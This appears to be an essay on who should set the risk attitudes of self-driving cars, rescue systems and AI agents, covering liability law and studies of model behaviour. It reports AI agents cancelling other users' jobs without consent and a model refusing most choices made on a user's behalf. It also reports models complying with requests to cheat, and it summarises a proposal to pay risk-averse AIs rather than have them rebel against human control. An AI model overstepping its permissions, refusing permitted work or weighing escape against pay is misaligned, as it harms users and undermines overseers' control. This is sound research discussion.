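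People have a stronger complaint about being held responsible for harm when someone else chose the framing. Designers who freely decide to copy cautious drivers can foresee the extra deaths, so they have little reason to complain. They have much more reason if the law required them to copy drivers. Similarly, an owner who chose a risk-neutral car over a cautious one has less reason to complain than a dispatcher whose employer installed the computer.

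### Sharing the responsibility

A popular alternative is to hold everyone involved partly responsible. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi, whom Thoma quotes, argue that AI's effects often come from many interactions among designers, developers, users, software and hardware, and that "with distributed agency comes distributed responsibility." The first of Keith Miller's rules for computing artefacts also divides moral responsibility among designers, users and others.

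Thoma objects that this works well only if the framing makes no practical difference. If users and designers would approve the same program, none of them can escape their share of the blame by saying the choice made no sense from their perspective. But in the rescue case they would approve different programs. Splitting the blame equally between the dispatcher and the software company doesn't determine where the computer should send the team, so somebody still has to choose the framing first.

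People can still share the cost of a policy that was framed from one level. Suppose a regulator requires every rescue computer to gamble, and the law makes rescue centres pay a third of any compensation and software suppliers the rest. The policy is framed entirely from the high level, but the centres and suppliers share the liability. Similarly, taxpayers pay for policies they voted against.

Blame is harder to share than costs. A dispatcher who would have sent the team to Accident 1 has no reason to reproach herself when the computer chooses the riskier option and nobody is saved. Assigning her even a third of the blame would be unfair. Thoma is right about framing, but the unfairness she describes is a stronger reason against sharing blame than against sharing costs.

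### Whether delegating makes people answerable

Porter's account offers a way for users and designers to share responsibility for harm as well as its cost. She argues that people who hand a decision to a machine are delegating. They start the task, and the machine takes a person's place with their authority. What the machine does is then attributable to them as if they had done it themselves, even if they later lost control or did not foresee the harm. Similarly, a drunk driver is responsible because he chose to drink and drive while still in control of himself.

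People delegate to a self-driving car at several levels. Engineers limit what the car does and confirm that it is ready, regulators approve it, and Jacinta hands over the driving. The car is her proxy in that it takes her place on the road, but its decision-making mainly represents the developers, within the limits that regulators set. Porter therefore calls it a proxy with two principals.

This suggests a partial reply to Thoma. Jacinta could answer for using the car on that trip, the engineers for how it weighs risks, and the regulators for approving it. Each would defend their own decision, with the scope it had when they made it.

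But if, as Porter holds, the car's choice is attributable to Jacinta as if she had made it herself, she has to answer for a lane change she would have refused to make. Porter adds that answering for the choice means justifying the decision to delegate, and that some principals may bear a greater share of the responsibility than others. Jacinta could then say that she had good reason to trust the car, without having to defend its attitude to risk.

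Porter's test for blame is demanding. To avoid blame, a principal must not have been negligent, the risk assessment must have considered moral questions such as whether the people exposed to the danger also benefit, and the purpose of using the machine must justify the risk. Porter classes a trip to the supermarket as morally neutral, which isn't enough to justify the risk. An owner who uses the car only for convenience is therefore blameworthy if it hurts someone, however careful she was.

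That seems too strict, since people wouldn't normally blame a careful driver who made the same trip in a more dangerous ordinary car. Porter replies that machines may behave in surprising ways that humans can't correct in time, and that a fault in one may affect every system of the same type. These are good reasons to expect more of manufacturers, but weaker reasons to blame an owner who has chosen the safer way to travel.

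The account also does not settle which lane the car should choose. On Thoma's question, Porter says that developers should pay adequate attention to users' needs and interests, since customisable settings could never cover everything a system does. But developers who have consulted cautious owners still have to decide whether to follow their wishes. A good purpose, such as taking patients to hospital, could justify using either a car that stays in lane or one that changes lanes.

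### Why the unlucky owner should not pay alone

Two owners may use identical self-driving cars in the same way, but only one of the cars may ever encounter someone stumbling at the roadside and kill them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin argue that it would be wrong to hold the unlucky owner personally responsible for the death, because she acted no differently from the other owner.

People often treat human drivers less evenly. Many drivers speed at some point, but the one who kills a child gets far more blame than the rest. The philosopher Thomas Nagel accepted this as a case of moral luck, in which chance affects how much blame a person deserves. He thought luck matters only if the driver was already at fault. A careful driver who kills a child will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself for. A driver who was speeding has reason to blame himself greatly for the death, though he would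 have had only slight reason to blame himself if the road had been empty.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no sharp line separates the faultless driver from the one who is slightly at fault. Even a careful driver knowingly puts other people at some risk. They argue that it would be absurd for luck to count for nothing when someone drove perfectly but for a great deal after the smallest lapse. They conclude that users are responsible only for taking the risk of using a car, a risk all users take. All users should therefore pay for the harm together, through a tax or mandatory insurance that could depend partly on how far they travel. This would cover cars whose owners maintain them well, keep them up to date and haven't tampered with them.

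Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin would limit, but not remove, manufacturers' liability if full liability would stop companies from developing cars that save lives. Patrick Lin had raised a worry about justifying the cars by the net number of lives saved. If automated cars halved the 32,000 annual road deaths in the United States, they might do so by saving 20,000 people and killing 4,000 others who would have lived. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin answer that nobody is sacrificed if introducing the cars is in everyone's ex ante interest.

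### What a levy would cost

Suppose 100,000 people each own a car that faces Changing Lanes once, and compensation is £1 million for each death. The owners could each pay for the crashes their own cars cause, or they could all pay an equal levy.

| | All cars stay in lane | All cars change lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of fatal crashes | 300 | 100 |
| Average number of deaths | 300 | 200 |
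| Bill for each unlucky owner | £1 million | £2 million |
| Average levy on every owner | £3,000 | £2,000 |

If the cars change lanes and owners pay individually, about 100 of the 100,000 owners get a bill for £2 million and the rest pay nothing. With a levy, each owner pays about £2,000, and rarely less than £1,600 or more than £2,400. Cautious owners should welcome the levy. An owner who squares the probability of avoiding the bill, as Buchak's sample agent would, should be willing to pay nearly £4,000 to avoid the risk.

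The levy also changes which program is in an owner's financial interest. Someone with £1.2 million could pay for one death but not two, so she might want her car to stay in lane if she had to pay individually. When everyone shares the cost, she saves £1,000 if all the cars change lanes. But the levy gives no new reason to change lanes to a driver who stays in lane because he is unwilling to risk killing two people.

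Equal levies work less well if owners can choose how their cars handle risk. An owner who sets her car to stay in lane adds £1,000 to the average cost of compensation, but her own levy rises by only a penny. The scheme could charge £3,000 for that setting and £2,000 for the other. She would then pay the full £1,000 for her caution, but other people would still face the added risk of death.

Thoma extends the argument from moral luck to the companies that sell the machines. Making them answer for the harm would also avoid singling out unlucky users, and it would then be natural to frame the choice from the companies' standpoint. This step is optional, though, because the owners who pay the levy don't control the design as a group, and each could still have a car that follows her own judgement.

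### Where British, EU and German law put the burden

British law already spreads much of the cost. Simmons & Simmons' *Liability to Licensing* (2026) explains that the rules rest on two statutes, one of which, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, is already in force. Under that Act, the insurer compensates the victim when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. Since all insured owners pay premiums, this arrangement resembles Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's proposal.

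Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a person sitting in an authorised car that is driving itself will generally not be criminally responsible for how it drives. According to Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, primary responsibility falls instead on the authorised self-driving entity, which may be the manufacturer.

Most of this regime has yet to start. The Act became law on 20 May 2024, and full implementation is expected in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The part on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026 enter into force*. Restrictions on the terms companies can use to market automated vehicles follow on 7 January 2027, as Simmons & Simmons'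 *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports. The restrictions matter for responsibility because a driver who wrongly believes her car can drive itself doesn't know when she has to watch the road.

The 2024 Act also partly settles the framing. It requires the government to publish safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and to improve road safety in Great Britain overall. The first aim compares a car's safety with a driver's, but doesn't require the car to copy the driver's choices. The second concerns safety across all roads. Together they favour changing lanes, which causes fewer fatal crashes and fewer deaths. But a fleet that was much safer than human drivers in general could probably meet both aims even if its cars stayed in lane in this rare situation.

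The principles are not final. On 17 June, Lightwood (2026) announced a consultation on a draft in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*. Bourne (2026) says in *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 driverless but not directionless* that the consultation covered ten proposed principles and ran until 9 September.

EU law puts more of the burden on manufacturers. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, and manufacturers are liable for injuries caused by defects even if they weren't negligent. If technical complexity makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one when the victim shows that it is likely. This closes much of the responsibility gap in compensation, because the victim doesn't have to show that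 any engineer foresaw the harm.

The directive doesn't specify how the manufacturer should frame its choices. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Suppose a car changes lanes and kills two people. Their families could argue that they were entitled to expect the car to stay in its lane, and the manufacturer could reply that its policy makes such deaths less common. A court would have to decide whether to judge the car by the single crash or by the policy.

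In Germany, the victim can claim from the vehicle's keeper, usually the owner, who is liable under the Road Traffic Act even when not at fault. For automated driving, the Act caps this liability at €10 million for deaths and injuries in one accident, twice the usual limit. The technical supervisor, the person who can approve a driverless car's exceptions to traffic rules, is liable for harm caused by their negligence, and the keeper must insure the supervisor.

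So a German keeper may have to pay for a choice that the manufacturer programmed and that neither the keeper nor the supervisor could have changed. German law already places liability at one level for a decision framed at another. This seems tolerable because the liability is financial, insurance spreads the cost, and the law doesn't accuse the keeper of wrongdoing.

### Whether users feel responsible for what they delegate

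If insurers and manufacturers carry most of the legal burden, users' choice of settings will depend more on whether they feel responsible. Thoma expects them to feel responsible because they are morally close to the harm. Experiments on cheating suggest that this feeling may depend on how people give a machine its instructions.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people in the United States to report ten die rolls. They paid one cent for each point reported, so honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60. In the first study, 597 participants either reported the rolls themselves or had a machine do it. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each possible roll, and others chose example data to train the machine. Another group turned a dial with seven settings from "maximize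 accuracy" to "maximize profit".

The second study, with 801 participants, let people choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar:

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules for the machine | About 75% |
| Chose the machine's training data | About 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15% |

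People cheated most when they could ask for profit without spelling out the lie. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make people more willing to cheat because they can avoid seeing themselves as dishonest. The figure for the dial may exaggerate the effect, since it counts as honest only those who chose the most accurate setting. However, the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

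When 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, they requested about as much cheating from machines as from people, so delegating to a machine wasn't enough by itself to increase the cheating they asked for. In a similar experiment on tax, those instructing a machine wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income on average, compared with 85.0% for those instructing a person.

The bigger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models, all now outdated, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. A human assistant's refusal makes the person giving the order think again, and a machine that complies removes that check.

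This is indirect evidence about how responsible people feel. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern in the answers. The stakes were also only a few cents, and a car owner might take more seriously a setting that could kill someone.

Still, the results are a reason to word personalisable settings carefully. An owner who selects "10% over the speed limit" has to ask explicitly for speeding, while one who moves a dial towards "faster journeys" can get it without asking. If the second owner feels less responsible for a crash, her setting is also a poorer guide to how she would have driven herself.

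## AI agents that act for individual users

Language-model agents take instructions in ordinary language, which can leave even more unspecified than a dial marked "faster journeys". In an example from Clatterbuck and colleagues, Nate and Kate each use an AI assistant to plan a dinner. Both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant that takes no reservations more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one that does. The chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant is about 50%. Nate would take that chance, while Kate would book the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only their tastes and the odds can't determine what to do for either of them.

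The same gap appears when an agent books a flight with a tight connection, invests savings or decides how long to hold out for a better price. In Thoma's terms, Kate is a low-level agent. The company that trains the model behind her assistant is a high-level agent, because it sets the starting behaviour of assistants that may act for millions of people.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to design such an assistant. A "proxy agent" represents its user and should take the risks she would take. An "off-the-shelf tool" is meant to get good results, and its developer sets or tightly limits its attitude to risk. Both can be moral proxies in Thoma's sense, but only the proxy agent follows the low-level response.

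A proxy makes the most sense when other people will treat what the agent does as the user's own conduct, for instance when it writes emails in her name. A tool has the advantage of a track record. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare it to an investment firm's menu of funds. In one such menu, $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in the conservative portfolio, with a largest loss of 14%, and to about $892,000 in the aggressive one, with a largest loss of 44%. An investor can use these figures to see what her caution is likely to cost, but a proxy tuned to one person has no comparable record.

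### Learning how cautious a user is

A developer who wants to build a proxy has to find out how cautious its user is. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider three methods:

- In imitation learning, the agent learns from what the user has actually done, such as her past trades.
- With prompting, she tells it in words, for example by asking for a restaurant booking and adding "be risk averse".
- In preference modelling, she compares pairs of options, and the system learns a scoring rule that predicts her choices.

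Preference modelling looks the most exact, because economists have long measured caution by having people choose between safe and risky options. In a well-known list of ten such choices, the safe option has the higher average payoff in the first four and the risky option has it in the last six, so a risk-neutral person switches to the risky option at the fifth. In the original experiments, between 56% and 81% of people kept choosing the safe option past the fourth choice.

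Clatterbuck and colleagues think that hypothetical lotteries are a poor basis for a proxy, because people's answers change with the stakes and the way the experimenter asks, and don't predict their real choices well. Asking people directly how willing they are to take risks works better. In a survey of 22,000 people in Germany, the answers to that question gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude. A single underlying trait explained about 60% of the variation in attitudes to risk, but much still depends on the situation, so someone who gambles with money may be careful about her health.

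Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a rough category and correcting it through use. After a bad result, such as a missed flight, the agent could tell the user that the result had a 20% chance and ask whether she still wants it to take such chances. This would reveal more than asking her to rate the result, though she may answer less carefully when she has just missed a flight.

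### User settings within developer limits

Clatterbuck and colleagues list five arrangements between complete deference to the user and one fixed attitude for everybody. In "deference with guardrails", the agent follows its user's attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. Developers could also set a default that users can partly adjust, or fix different attitudes for different tasks, so that a financial agent is more careful than one that books restaurants.

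"The moral proxy problem" recommends some limits on agents that act for individual users, mainly to prevent recklessness. An extremely daring investment agent might put all of a client's savings into lottery tickets, and a developer who offered it could share the blame. The paper gives no general rule for where recklessness begins, since that depends on the stakes and the task.

A limit on the user's attitude to risk can also fail to protect other people. Suppose a passenger is very cautious about being late. Her car may calculate that driving 30 mph over the speed limit gives her the best chance of arriving on time. Driving that fast would endanger everybody on the road, so a useful limit has to apply to the risks the car imposes on other people.

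When users bear the risks themselves, letting them adjust an agent's settings within limits is a good compromise. Developers still influence the choice. If most agents in a market take more risks than people usually do, cautious users may have to take more risks too, as careful drivers do when the surrounding traffic is speeding.

When other people bear the risks, the compromise leaves much of the moral proxy problem to whoever sets the limits. Suppose each rescue centre sets its computer's caution as a number k, and the computer weights a probability p as pᵏ. A k of 1 is risk neutral, and the developer allows nothing above 1.5. If Accident 2 offers a choice between saving one person for certain and a 50% chance of saving three, the gamble is worth 1.06 lives even at the most cautious setting, so every centre has to gamble. If the chance is 34%, the gamble is worth 0.59 lives at that setting,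 and a centre can choose the certain rescue. A maximum of 2 would let centres choose the certain rescue in both cases, so the developer's choice of maximum determines whether any centre can avoid the gamble at 50%.

The developer could instead let a centre choose the certain rescue only if the expected loss is no more than 0.1 lives. The centre could then be cautious in the 34% version, where the expected loss is 0.02 lives, but not in the 50% version, where it is 0.5. This rule seems easier to justify to accident victims because it limits what they stand to lose, and it still leaves the choice to the dispatcher when the expected loss from her caution is small. But somebody has to set the limit, and the sensible way to do that is to consider all the rescues it will affect.

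### How current models choose for people

Many users will never adjust a setting, so the model's default matters. In the token gambles that Mikaelson and colleagues offered, a risk-neutral model switches to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens. GPT models had become nearly risk-neutral by GPT-5.1, which switched at 9.29.

Most older models could calculate expected values, but they more often let the details of a situation outweigh the result. When GPT-4o chose the option with the higher expected value, its written reasoning ignored the scenario 35% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. If a user explains her circumstances to an agent like GPT-5.6, they may make no difference to its decision.

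The full results for choices on a human's behalf show how much the models differ:

| Model | Switching point for itself | Switching point for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 |
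| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 |

The task didn't describe a particular person, so the models that became more cautious were relying on a guess about people in general. Most people are somewhat cautious, which makes that guess right more often than a guess of neutrality, but it would suit Kate and not Nate.

The guess can also depend on how the choice is presented. Mikaelson and colleagues found that showing Claude Opus 5 all the sure amounts together instead of separately moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens, more than the difference between choosing for itself and choosing for a human. When they repeated the same question, Opus 5's switching point had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with about 0.03 or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. These figures show that Opus 5's answers varied more, which contradicts the paper's statement that it is substantially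 more stable than the other leading models compared.

Testing an agent with small sums before trusting it with savings can also mislead a user, because the agent may be more risk-averse when the stakes are larger. Claude Sonnet 5 was risk-neutral about tokens, but in gambles over money it gave up about 10% of the average payoff for certainty when that payoff was $10, and 24% when it was $10 million. For Opus 5, the figures were about 5% and 15%.

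Some of this caution may reflect a judgement about what the money is for. In a scenario about a teachers' pension fund, Opus 5 chose a steady return over a gamble with a higher average return. It explained that the fund had promised fixed pensions, so a shortfall would hurt retired teachers more than a surplus would help them. This argument relies on diminishing marginal utility and doesn't require pure risk aversion. Even GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became strongly cautious in this scenario.

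Claude Opus 5.5 refused to make 69% of the token choices on behalf of a human. These refusals don't look like a considered policy, such as returning the decision to the user. In a task about the model's own autonomy, it refused 89% of the time when the prompt described the gamble first and 1% of the time when it described the sure option first.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

AI companies also publish instructions on how their models should weigh one user's wishes against the interests of others. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives an example of high-level framing. Claude usually can't verify who is writing to it, so Anthropic asks it to imagine everyone who could plausibly send the same message and to consider which response would be the best policy for all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one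 sender in a million would misuse the answer. Claude can answer others even if most senders mean harm, because the answer would help them do little harm.

Suppose 10,000 people send the same request. Answering would give 9,999 of them one unit of benefit each, but the last person would use the answer to do 100,000 units of harm. Refusing is the best policy, although almost every sender deserves an answer. Like the cautious dispatcher, these senders lose something because of a policy designed for a much larger group.

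However, their loss has a different cause. A risk-neutral model that considered only one message would also refuse, because answering has an expected value of about −9 units when the model can't tell who is asking. Considering all 10,000 senders makes a rare harm harder to overlook, but it doesn't change which response has the better average. The dispatcher in the rescue case already knows the odds, and grouping the choices matters there because she is cautious.

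Anthropic takes a more low-level approach when a legal activity is dangerous only to the user. Claude should then usually put her autonomy ahead of its concern for her welfare. The constitution treats risks differently depending on who bears them, much as the case against paternalism would suggest.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, focuses on whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers (here, businesses that build products with its models), then instructions from users. Below these are defaults that developers and users can change. A travel company could tell its booking agent never to buy a non-refundable ticket, and a traveller who wanted to take that risk couldn't override the instruction. If the company gave no such instruction, the traveller could decide.

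This is a working version of user settings within limits set by two organisations. Anthropic has a broadly similar but less strict ranking of itself, the businesses that use Claude and their users. Such a ranking determines whose instruction an agent follows when two conflict, but not how cautious the agent should be when nobody has told it, as in Kate's request for a dinner booking.

### Agents that are cautious about their own resources

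High-level agents don't always want risk-neutral machines. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that developers should try to make AI agents cautious about money, computing power and other resources that the agents themselves control. They worry that an AI might have goals its developers didn't intend and consider escaping human control to pursue them.

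Their proposal is to pay such an AI to cooperate. Suppose it thinks a rebellion has a 50% chance of winning it all the resources in the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. But Thornley and MacAskill suggest training it to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Its utility can never exceed 1, so a rebellion is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep a promise to pay it x dollars. Cooperation is then worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. Paid as a wage, that is about 10 cents a day. The deal works only while the AI considers payment more likely than a successful rebellion, so it would fail with an AI that was almost certain to win.

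An AI with this utility function that refuses one gamble will also refuse a long series of independent ones, whether it faces them all itself or shares them with its copies. The function is exponential, like that of the dispatcher who would refuse any number of gambles, so Samuelson's theorem applies at every level of wealth.

Even a risk-neutral developer that controls many agents would want this caution from them, because the expected harm from rebellion is so large. The caution concerns the agent's resources, so it doesn't imply that the agent should be cautious with its user's money.

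Forethought compares such an agent to a hedge fund trader, who may be careful with her own savings but gets a bonus for taking good risks with the fund's money. Suppose a user wants her agent to prefer a 50% chance of winning her $300 over a sure $100. If an agent with the utility function above kept the winnings, it would choose the sure $100, which has a utility of 0.63 compared with 0.48 for the gamble. The user could instead keep the winnings and pay the agent about $10.50 for a $100 result, $35.70 for a $300 result and nothing for a loss. These payments have utilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0, so the agent gambles on her behalf because the gamble is worth 0.15 to it and the sure $100 only 0.1.

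The separation may be harder to achieve in training. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried to teach this attitude to four open models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote twelve versions of a first-person description of a cautious character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They included the description in the instructions for one copy of each model, and trained a second copy to respond like the first without seeing the description.

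The training made models substantially more cautious, especially the two Gemma models. Their caution also spread strongly to choices about computing time and more weakly to choices about saving lives and about money for another user. A rescue dispatcher or an investor who wanted a risk-neutral agent might therefore get a more cautious one because of a safety measure that had nothing to do with them.

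The training had other side effects too: all four models came to prefer immediate rewards more, and the best-trained version of the largest Gemma model turned down favourable gambles that it should have accepted under the target utility function. The models' general ability changed little. The results provide only limited evidence about a powerful agent with a real opportunity to rebel, because the models were much smaller than leading ones (9 to 31 billion parameters) and the tests used hypothetical choices.

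An agent's risk aversion could also affect users if the agent cares about more than its own pay. Forethought describes a risk-averse AI whose only goal is human welfare. Such an AI might refuse a very beneficial instruction because following it would slightly increase the chance of a terrible future. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and prefer agents that follow instructions within limits.

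### One agent for each user or one for everybody

Giving every user a separate agent doesn't guarantee independent decisions. Agents that run on the same model may respond to the same information in the same way, which raises Conitzer's question again about where one agent ends and another begins. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, the agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. The average journey rose from 64 minutes to 95, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' journeys averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

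Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared separate agents with a single coordinator more directly. They built 77 scenarios in which several users' requests compete for a limited resource, and tested up to five models in each setting. Either each user had an agent that could message the others, or one agent served everybody. The results for Claude Opus 5 show how much the difference varied:

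| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for software changes before a release | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Full clinic calendar, with medical details spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 70% | 85% |

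In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often.

These failures have little to do with attitudes to risk. In the computing task, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of 16. In the shared orders, the agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the special request, but often paid before the message arrived. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents often booked urgent patients for a later day because they were reluctant to move a routine appointment.

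A common rule often solved the problem while letting users keep their own agents. Paliskara and colleagues told the clinic agents to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and book before ending the call. Across all the clinic scenarios, Opus 5's success rate rose from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. For shared orders, the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. When they reran the failed Opus 5 orders with this block, 73% honoured the request, compared with 46% when they reran them unchanged. Most users would probably welcome rules like these, as drivers might welcome a common following distance.

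The computing budget is a harder case because improving the group's total can require making someone worse off. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between about four and seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. A researcher whose job was cancelled would still have grounds to complain, even if the group got more done.

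Appointing a lead agent to rank the jobs by value also improved the total. With a lead, the team did better than a single coordinator in groups of four and eight users. A laboratory could agree on a lead beforehand and decide whose work comes first. But agents that meet in a public booking system may have no lead, and their users may have no shared employer or regulator who could appoint one.
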